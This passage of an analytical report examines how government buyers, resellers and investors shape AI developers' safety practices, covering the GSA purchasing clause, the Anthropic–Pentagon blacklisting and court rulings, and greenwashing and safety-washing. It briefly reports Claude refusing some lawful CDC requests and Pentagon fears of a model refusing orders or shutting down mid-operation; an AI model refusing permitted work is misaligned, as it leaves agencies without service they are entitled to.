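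The June draft required sellers to report "incidents" within 72 hours, but it borrowed the definition from a federal cybersecurity law. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group of government contractors, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this left AI-specific incidents undefined. The definition would clearly have covered an intruder stealing an agency's chat records, but probably not a model giving an employee working instructions for making a pathogen.

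The government can also use its power to test and suspend models for political ends. The tests may look for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though the shorter text leaves less room for it. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance can't tell whether an agency will suspend its model for being unsafe or for giving an unwelcome answer.

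It is also unclear how much a suspension would cost a developer. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user until 31 October 2026, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). At that price, two million federal employees would have brought in $2 million, or 0.02% of the revenue of the invented developer that earns $10 billion a year. Developers presumably offer such prices because they hope to charge much more later, so an agency's main leverage is the threat to withhold future business. That threat weakens once thousands of employees depend on the product.

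### How flow-down works for a small reseller

Many agencies buy AI from companies that build on another developer's model. Flow-down clauses pass the seller's duties on to its suppliers, so a rule can reach a developer that has no contract with the government.

Suppose a company with 12 employees charges an agency $400,000 a year for a tool that searches old case files. The tool sends each question to a frontier developer's model. The company accepted the developer's standard terms online, pays it $40,000 a year, and has never spoken to anyone there.

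Under the March draft, the reseller was responsible for the developer's compliance. The June draft gave it two ways to show that it had taken care. It could put the relevant duties into its contract with the developer, or get a signed statement from someone with authority at the developer that those duties had been met. The reseller also had to give the agency 30 days' notice before any planned material change to the model.

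The developer has little reason to cooperate. The reseller accounts for 0.0004% of the developer's revenue, and paying a lawyer to read the request would probably cost more than the account earns. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, major providers don't negotiate their standard terms or issue statements for individual contracts. A reseller often learns about a change to a model only when the developer publishes release notes. The coalition represents sellers, who benefit from lighter duties, but its description is consistent with the difference in size between resellers and developers.

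The reseller can decline the contract, which leaves the agency with fewer and larger suppliers, or it can sign and hope the model complies. If it knowingly certifies something it can't support, it risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. For example, if the agency had to scrap a year's work worth $400,000, the reseller could owe $1.2 million plus fines. The developer would owe nothing because it made no promises. The rule would penalize a company that can't see inside the model or change it.

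The current clause is easier on the reseller than the March draft was. The reseller must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, keep records of the vetting, and report a material violation within 72 hours. If the agency cancels because of a breach and spends $250,000 removing the tool, the reseller owes at most $100,000, or 25% of the order. Under the March draft, it could have owed the full $250,000. But the reseller still has to pass the clause on to the developer, because the developer receives the agency's questions, and still cannot make the developer accept it.

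It could avoid that problem by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and running it on its own servers. The developer would then never handle government data, so it would not count as a subcontractor. Nvidia had argued for such a rule during the consultation, saying that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who made the model. This makes sense for privacy, since a publisher can't leak records it never receives, but it works badly for model safety because a model's dangerous abilities come from its training, wherever it runs.

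The contractors' coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the frontier developers and publish a list of models that contractors may use. The government has far more leverage than a reseller with a $40,000 account, and a developer would have to negotiate only once. GSA would then have to judge the developers' safety itself, which the present clause largely leaves to contractors. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The company called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for how somebody else's AI behaves, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

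### California, local governments and Europe

California Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed in March 2026, directed state officials to develop certifications in which companies selling AI to the state would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. A written certification lets the state hold a seller to the safeguards described in it, but these subjects concern how people use a model more than what it can do.

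Cities have less money to bargain with, so some of them share standard forms and contract terms. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have joined. Its AI FactSheet is a standard form on which a vendor describes a system's training data, performance and known limits. The coalition also publishes a model agreement that a city can attach to its contracts. A vendor can reuse a completed form for other cities, which makes it easier to comply. But each city decides whether to turn away a vendor that refuses, so the vendor of a popular product can probably find cities that won't insist.

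European buyers can use model contract clauses that a network of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, updated in March 2025. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A supplier that accepts it agrees to manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, allow human oversight and submit to audits. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary and don't cover commercial matters such as payment. A city has leverage over a local software firm that wants the contract, but if the firm depends on a frontier model, it faces the same difficulty as the American reseller.

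Britain's central government has relied mostly on guidance and disclosure. A policy note of March 2024 gave purchasing officials sample questions about whether bidders use AI to write their tenders or deliver the service. Officials were to use the answers for information, not to score bids. Government departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a transparency standard. Both measures help the public see what the state is using, but neither requires developers to test their models.

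| Rule | Who checks | What happens after a failure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency using the AI | The agency pauses the system, unless it grants a waiver | Buyer's own use |
| M-25-22 | The purchasing agency | Whatever the contract provides | Value, performance and lock-in |
| M-26-04 | Largely the vendor, on the agency's behalf | Whatever the contract provides | Accuracy and political neutrality |
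| GSA clause | The seller; the government may test | Suspension, cancellation, capped removal costs | Government data, with some model safety |
| California's N-5-26 | State officials, from sellers' certifications | Depends on the certifications the state adopts | Harmful uses and civil rights |
| GovAI Coalition forms | Each city | The city may refuse to buy | Buyer's own use |
| EU model clauses | The buyer, through audits and documents | Remedies for breach of contract | Buyer's own use |
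| UK disclosure rules | The purchasing department | No specific penalty | Transparency |

### Can purchasing offices do this work?

A form is useful only if someone can understand the answers and is willing to reject a vendor because of them. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that decades-old purchasing rules still determine which AI purchases are reviewed. Cities got some tools through free trials, small purchases or updates to software they already had, without the competitive bidding in which officials would normally ask questions. Employees also said some vendors refused to share information about how their systems worked or performed.

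The study covers too few cities to show how common such refusals are. A vendor may refuse because it regards its test results as a trade secret, or because it is a customer of the company that trained the model and doesn't have them. The city then has to give up the product or buy it without the document, and the department that asked for the product usually wants it soon.

In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, reviewed the guidance available to British councils. It found that the guidance gave no clear overall account of how to buy AI in the public interest and did not consistently define important terms such as fairness. Without an agreed measure of fairness, a purchasing officer who asks whether a system is fair will have trouble rejecting any answer.

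National agencies have more specialists but don't always learn from each other. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, recommended that several large agencies, including the Defense Department, collect lessons from their AI contracts and apply them to later ones.

The time needed to check vendors' documents is itself a problem. If a city buys 60 AI tools a year and properly checking each vendor's documents takes 15 hours, the checks take 900 hours, or about half of one specialist's working year, before anyone tests a product. If ten cities bought the same tools and divided the checking, each would need only 90 hours. But they would have to trust one another's reviews, and one city's mistake would affect the other nine, much as a famous investor's poor check can mislead the funds that follow it.

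### What corporate customers ask for

Companies usually check an AI supplier the way they check any other software supplier. Their security staff send a questionnaire that asks, for example, who can read the company's data, how long the supplier keeps it, and whether the supplier trains models on it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a set of more than 200 AI controls in 2025 with a matching questionnaire, so suppliers can answer once for many customers. Large developers also hand out standard documents, such as independent auditors' reports on data security. The contractors' coalition asked GSA to accept these documents in place of individual promises from developers, which suggests commercial buyers generally settle for them.

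Some buyers also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft has required one from some of its AI suppliers, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Large customers can easily enforce this requirement because they do not have to test anything themselves. But the certificate covers a developer's procedures, not the safety of its models.

Organisations that have publicly stopped using an AI product have mostly done so to protect their own secrets. Samsung barred its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after employees put sensitive code into ChatGPT. The US House of Representatives told its staff in 2024 not to use Microsoft's Copilot because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. Several governments banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices in 2025, largely over data security. These buyers had a strong motive because they would have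 suffered the loss themselves. They acted quickly, and suppliers responded with business versions that promise not to train on customers' data.

xAI seems to have temporarily lost a sale because of its model's behaviour, which is rare. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. *Wired* reported the following month that GSA had been about to offer Grok to federal agencies and dropped it after the posts. In September, GSA announced a deal for Grok at 42 cents per agency, so the scandal seems to have delayed the sale by a couple of months. The posts were also public, so a buyer could notice them much more easily than a missing test for dangerous abilities.

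A bank that rejects a model after its own tests rarely announces it, and the developer has no reason to either, so buyers may have more influence than the public cases suggest. But there is no well-documented case of a large customer leaving a frontier developer because the developer had skipped a test for catastrophic risks.

### The UN Working Group's recommendations

In a June 2025 report to the Human Rights Council, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of five independent experts, applied the UN Guiding Principles to governments and companies that buy or use AI. It found that many of them do so without properly checking the effects on human rights. It called for such checks throughout a system's life, public information about the systems in use, and remedies for the people they harm. It also wanted governments to prohibit AI systems that are incompatible with human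 rights, such as those used for mass surveillance.

The report's recommendations go further than most purchasing rules because they cover people outside the contract. An employer that buys software to sort job applications would have to consider the applicants as well as its own legal risk, and use its leverage over the seller if the software discriminated against them. The report carries no penalties, so it depends on governments to write its recommendations into law or into their own contracts. It also deals mainly with harm from the way buyers use AI. A company could check that its hiring software treats applicants fairly without ever asking whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

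## What happens when buyers or investors want weaker safeguards?

A government can drop a developer for having safeguards that are too strict as well as too weak. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from military work after the company refused to sell Claude without two limits on its use.

### The contract and the two limits

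American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic set looser terms for the military than for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

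Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. If an officer had broken them, the company would probably have found out only through a leak.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

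Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026).

### The case for each side

The government mainly argued that the decision belonged to elected officials. Voters choose the president, who commands the military, and Congress writes the laws the military must obey, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to gain a veto over military operations.

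A senior official also raised a practical objection in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that many uses fall into a grey area and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each one with a supplier. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor can react, and the Pentagon and the supplier might disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare. A commander under attack may not have time to ask for an exception, but according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get one.

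The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a lawful order. It pointed out that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Officials also said that after the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked the software firm Palantir about Claude's role in a way that suggested disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

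Anthropic's argument was mainly about what its product could safely do. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law didn't anticipate AI. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and read public posts. Doing this to millions of people would once have taken an enormous staff, but a model could do it cheaply. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

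The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little and added little protection. The real disagreement was over who would interpret the limits and whether they would still apply if law or policy changed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's best-known AI project, called the limits reasonable.

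### The blacklist and the replacement

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and said the two sides were "very close".

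On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected these principles, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026). In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". A limit that depends on current policy could disappear when the policy changes, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have meant different things by similar words.

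OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models for unclassified work without the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The official who spoke to Axios said before the deadline that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work. But OpenAI said publicly that the government shouldn't label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Two courts, two answers

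Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge his actions in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. In Washington, an appeals court refused to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it in September by two votes to one.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
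| Law | A military purchasing law that Congress first passed after a 2010 review | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later chance to respond was enough |
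| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked. But she found that the government had gone much further to make an example of a critic. The government justified its actions with a four-page memo citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

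The appeals court's majority answered that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. It held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reading, an honest supplier can be a risk if it can limit how its product works. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also raised the possibility of a model shutting down during an operation.

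The military tests each new version before using it, though no test covers every situation. At the May hearing, two judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as a defence against deceptive sabotage. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its members have a stake in the result.

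On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

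The Trump administration is divided over Anthropic. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled that relations with the company were improving (Reuters, *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief*, 2026), but a top Pentagon official then reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

### What Anthropic's investors did

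Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its investors disagreed about the dispute.

Some of Anthropic's investors pressed for a settlement. The VC firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Other investors called their contacts in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban that would cover every Pentagon contractor. Some blamed Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person briefed on the matter called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some investors also thought he couldn't give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance.

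Two investors criticised Anthropic in Mathews' *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (2026). J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position.

The largest investors said little in public. According to Albergotti, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and also sells cloud computing to the government. Silence didn't always mean disagreement. One investor feared that speaking up would inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked it to stay quiet. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia sent Hegseth a letter expressing concern but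 didn't name Anthropic in it.

Others supported the company openly. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic and said the company had done the right thing either way. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital defended Amodei in an Italian newsletter. Several responsible-investment organisations, which may not have been shareholders, took part in the Washington case on Anthropic's side, including Investor Advocates for Social Justice and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

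### What the dispute cost

By early March, Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, was about $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Most of the revenue growth probably came before the ban, since Trump had announced it only days earlier.

The blacklist also drove business away. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried, and one partner moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic warned the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's March order prevented some of that loss, but the company said in September that the designation had still cost it billions. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according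 to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Anthropic raised a record sum in its November listing despite the dispute. It might have raised more without the dispute, or less if customers and employees had seen it give in.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

As an ordinary customer, the Pentagon had little leverage. Its contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in early March. If Anthropic kept 60 cents of each dollar, as the invented developer in the first section does, losing the contract would cost it at most $60 million a year, the same as the loss from the hospital chain that the invented developer ignored.

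The designation was a much bigger threat because it could make other companies leave too. If it had cost Anthropic $3 billion in yearly revenue, the company would have lost $1.8 billion in profit, or thirty times as much. Anthropic still refused, but it had good reason to hope that a court would intervene, and one did within a month. So its refusal doesn't show that a developer would survive, or even risk, a ban that took full effect.

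The government also needed the product. An official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because other developers were behind in specialised government uses. In April, while the military was still excluding Anthropic, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity.

The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic change its terms, but it could buy from OpenAI instead. Anthropic could, at least on paper, keep its own model out of uses it considered unsafe, but it couldn't set a standard for other developers. Protecting the public from the two uses Anthropic refused therefore depends mostly on the law and on the replacement suppliers' contracts.

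### Microsoft and the OpenAI board

Investors were more successful at OpenAI in 2023. On 17 November its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and investors had no seats on its board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

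Microsoft and venture investors such as Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

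The board had legal authority over the company, but it couldn't run a laboratory without staff. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible by offering them jobs. At Anthropic, the risk of losing employees was instead a reason not to give in to the Pentagon. Employees may therefore decide whether investors' pressure succeeds, particularly when a rival can hire them quickly.

It is less clear that the OpenAI board was defending safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and misled the board about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Investors didn't ask the company to drop a safeguard. But they helped reverse a decision by directors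 whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and future directors may hesitate to make a similar one.

### Investors and the calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei and the heads of other AI developers talked about slowing the development of the most advanced AI. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported that investors began to weigh what a slowdown might cost them, and described optimism about AI as the main driver of the stock market's gains over the previous year.

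Shares in an AI company are worth a lot because investors expect large profits later. Suppose investors want an 8% return and value a developer at $100 billion. If a slowdown delayed all its future profits by a year, the company would be worth $100 billion/1.08, or about $92.6 billion. Shareholders would lose about $7.4 billion, although the company would save some of its planned training spending. A joint slowdown would at least prevent rivals from taking its customers.

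This also weakens the argument that investors who own the whole market will favour caution, since they also own the companies that benefit from the AI boom. A pension fund with $100 billion in shares, a fifth of it in companies whose value depends on AI, would lose about $1.5 billion from the same one-year delay. It would gain from the delay only if the extra time reduced its expected losses from AI accidents by more than that. The fund can see a fall in share prices the same day, but it can only guess how much the delay has reduced those expected losses.

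### Why looser terms are easier to demand

Buyers and investors can push for weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. Buyers use the same tools in either case, such as contract terms, cancellation and exclusion. An early draft of GSA's purchasing clause would have extended a demand like Hegseth's to civilian agencies.

Demands for weaker safeguards are often easier to enforce than demands for stronger ones. In the first section's example, the large ministry would discover a skipped safeguard only half the time, so the developer faced an expected penalty of $720 million. If the ministry instead wants a restriction removed, it always knows when the developer refuses to sign, so the expected penalty doubles to $1.44 billion. Removing a contractual restriction also costs the developer almost nothing, while testing a model costs money and delays its release.

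Some of these demands are reasonable. A public health agency needs to ask questions about diseases that a public chatbot might refuse to answer, and a military analyst needs to ask about weapons. A buyer that wants fewer restrictions may also have better safeguards of its own, such as secure computers and trained staff. But outsiders can rarely check those safeguards, especially when the work is secret.

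A new government can also reverse these demands, as Trump did when he revoked the order on contractors' hiring and replaced it with nearly the opposite demand. A later defence secretary could require every AI supplier to accept the two limits that Anthropic defended. If the September ruling stands, that secretary might even try to use the 2018 law against a developer that refused.

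## Can investors and buyers tell safe conduct from greenwashing?

An investor or buyer that wants stronger safeguards first has to find out which companies have them. Because a reputation for care attracts money, some companies claim better environmental or social conduct than the facts support. This is called greenwashing, and the same practice with safety claims is called safety-washing. Greenwashing has been documented for longer, and much of that record concerns investors themselves.

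### Funds that sign and funds that change

Signatories of the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which date from 2006, promise to consider environmental, social and governance issues when they choose investments, and to act on them as owners. More than 5,000 institutions have signed. A pension fund looking for a manager who will press AI developers on safety might reasonably start with that list.

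*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the shares held by signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment with those held by other institutions. Outside the United States, signatories owned companies with better ESG scores. American signatories' portfolios scored no better than other institutions', and scored worse if the signatory had joined late, served retail customers or had recently earned poor returns. The paper attributed the American result partly to commercial motives and partly to managers' doubts about whether the law allowed them to put ESG goals ahead of returns.

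*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2023) followed American mutual funds before and after their managers signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. Signing brought in a lot of new money, but the funds' ESG scores didn't improve, and they didn't support environmental proposals more at shareholder meetings. A minority of funds did change their portfolios, but investors couldn't have identified them from the signature.

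A label is informative when managers who don't meet its standard find it hard to get. Suppose 50 of 100 fund managers really apply ESG criteria and 50 don't. If all the genuine managers sign a pledge, along with 40 of the others, then 50 of the 90 signatories (56%) are genuine, which is barely better than picking a manager at random. If joining instead required passing an inspection that 45 genuine managers and 10 of the others would pass, 45 of the 55 members (82%) would be genuine. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) introduced minimum requirements in 2018, but by 2020 it had expelled only five signatories for failing them.

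The best-known greenwashing case is that of DWS, the fund manager that Deutsche Bank controls. DWS had told clients that ESG was part of its DNA. In 2021 Desiree Fixler, its former head of sustainability, said that the firm had exaggerated how widely it used ESG criteria. German police searched its offices in May 2022, and its chief executive resigned the next day. DWS paid $19 million to settle with the SEC in 2023, and Frankfurt prosecutors fined it €25 million in 2025. Invesco, an American manager, paid $17.5 million in 2024. It had claimed that 70% to 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", but it had counted index funds that did not consider ESG.

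These fines are small relative to the business. If a false label brings in $10 billion of clients' money at a fee of 0.5%, the manager earns $50 million a year from it, and a $19 million penalty equals less than five months of those fees. Investors punished DWS more harshly than the authorities did, and its shares fell by more than 10% in one day in August 2021 after reports of the American investigation. But both punishments depended on an insider who was willing to speak, much as the cybersecurity cases against defence suppliers did.

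### Why ESG raters disagree

Most investors buy scores from rating firms instead of investigating companies' conduct themselves, and those firms often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six large firms gave to the same companies. The correlation between any two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation of 0.92. Among the components of the ratings, the average correlation was highest for the environment, at 0.53, and lowest for governance, at 0.30.

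The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories to find out why the ratings differed. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, because raters used different evidence to judge the same subject. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Differences in scope, such as whether a rater included lobbying, accounted for 38%. The weights raters gave each category explained only 6%, so an investor can't fix the problem by reweighting the scores to suit its own values.

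Differences like these can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two raters score three companies from 0 to 10 and take a simple average. They agree completely about emissions.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (both raters) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Labour, judged by staff turnover (first rater) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Labour, judged by lawsuits (second rater) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Lobbying (second rater only) | 1 | 6 | 8 |
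| **First rater's average** | **8.5** | **6** | **4.5** |
| **Second rater's average** | **4** | **6** | **7** |

Alder comes first with one rater and last with the other. Even without the lobbying score, the labour measure would put Alder last with the second rater, with an average of 5.5, below Birch and Cedar. Neither rater has made a mistake. Alder can truthfully advertise the first rating, and a fund that chooses a rater that scores its holdings highly can truthfully say that it holds only highly rated companies.

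Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A firm that scored well with one rater in some categories tended to score well with the same rater in the others, which suggests that a rater's general impression of a company influences its scores in each category. Disagreement between raters also weakens the pressure on companies to reform. If Alder cuts its lawsuits, only one of its two ratings improves, so the reward for reform is smaller and harder to predict.

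### False claims about what AI can do

In March 2024 the SEC brought its first cases over "AI-washing", meaning false claims about using AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said that it fed its clients' data into a model that predicted which companies would do well, but it hadn't built one. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a total of $400,000. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, which needed human help with most orders. Three months later, prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app called Nate with fraud, alleging that he had raised over $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines did it by hand.

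These claims were fairly easy to disprove because an investigator could count the orders that people had typed in. Nobody can check a developer's claim that its model is "safe" by a similar count. American courts also tend to treat vague statements of good intent as too general to have misled investors. Goldman Sachs shareholders sued for more than a decade over lines such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business", and in 2023 an appeals court refused to let them continue as a group.

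Lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that promises "rigorous testing" risks very little, but if it promises 200 hours of outside testing before every release and does only 150, it can be shown to have broken its promise. The specific promise is far more useful to an investor, but it could also lead to a lawsuit.

### Did developers keep their promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies joined by the summer of 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting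 model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

Like Amnesty's scores for venture funds, these measure only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Such a study shows investors which companies talk about security, which is some evidence of which ones are secure.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Several did so on time, but xAI released only a draft, followed by a finished version in August. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best features of all twelve would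 have reached only 52%. So a buyer who asks whether a developer has a safety framework will usually be told yes, but will learn little about its quality.

The most widely quoted comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unchecked development of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire that some of the companies answered. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area from A (4 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged the grades.

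| Company | Grade | Points out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than people. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large enough that a different panel would probably have found it too. The differences within each group are small and depend on judgments about what to count. OpenAI led the White House study and came second in this ranking, so AI developers, like ESG-rated companies, can choose which ranking to mention.

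Test results can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and on general ability. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, do no new safety work, and still report progress on safety. An investor comparing two models would have to check whether the safer-looking one scored higher on safety than its general ability would predict.

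### Rewriting the safety framework

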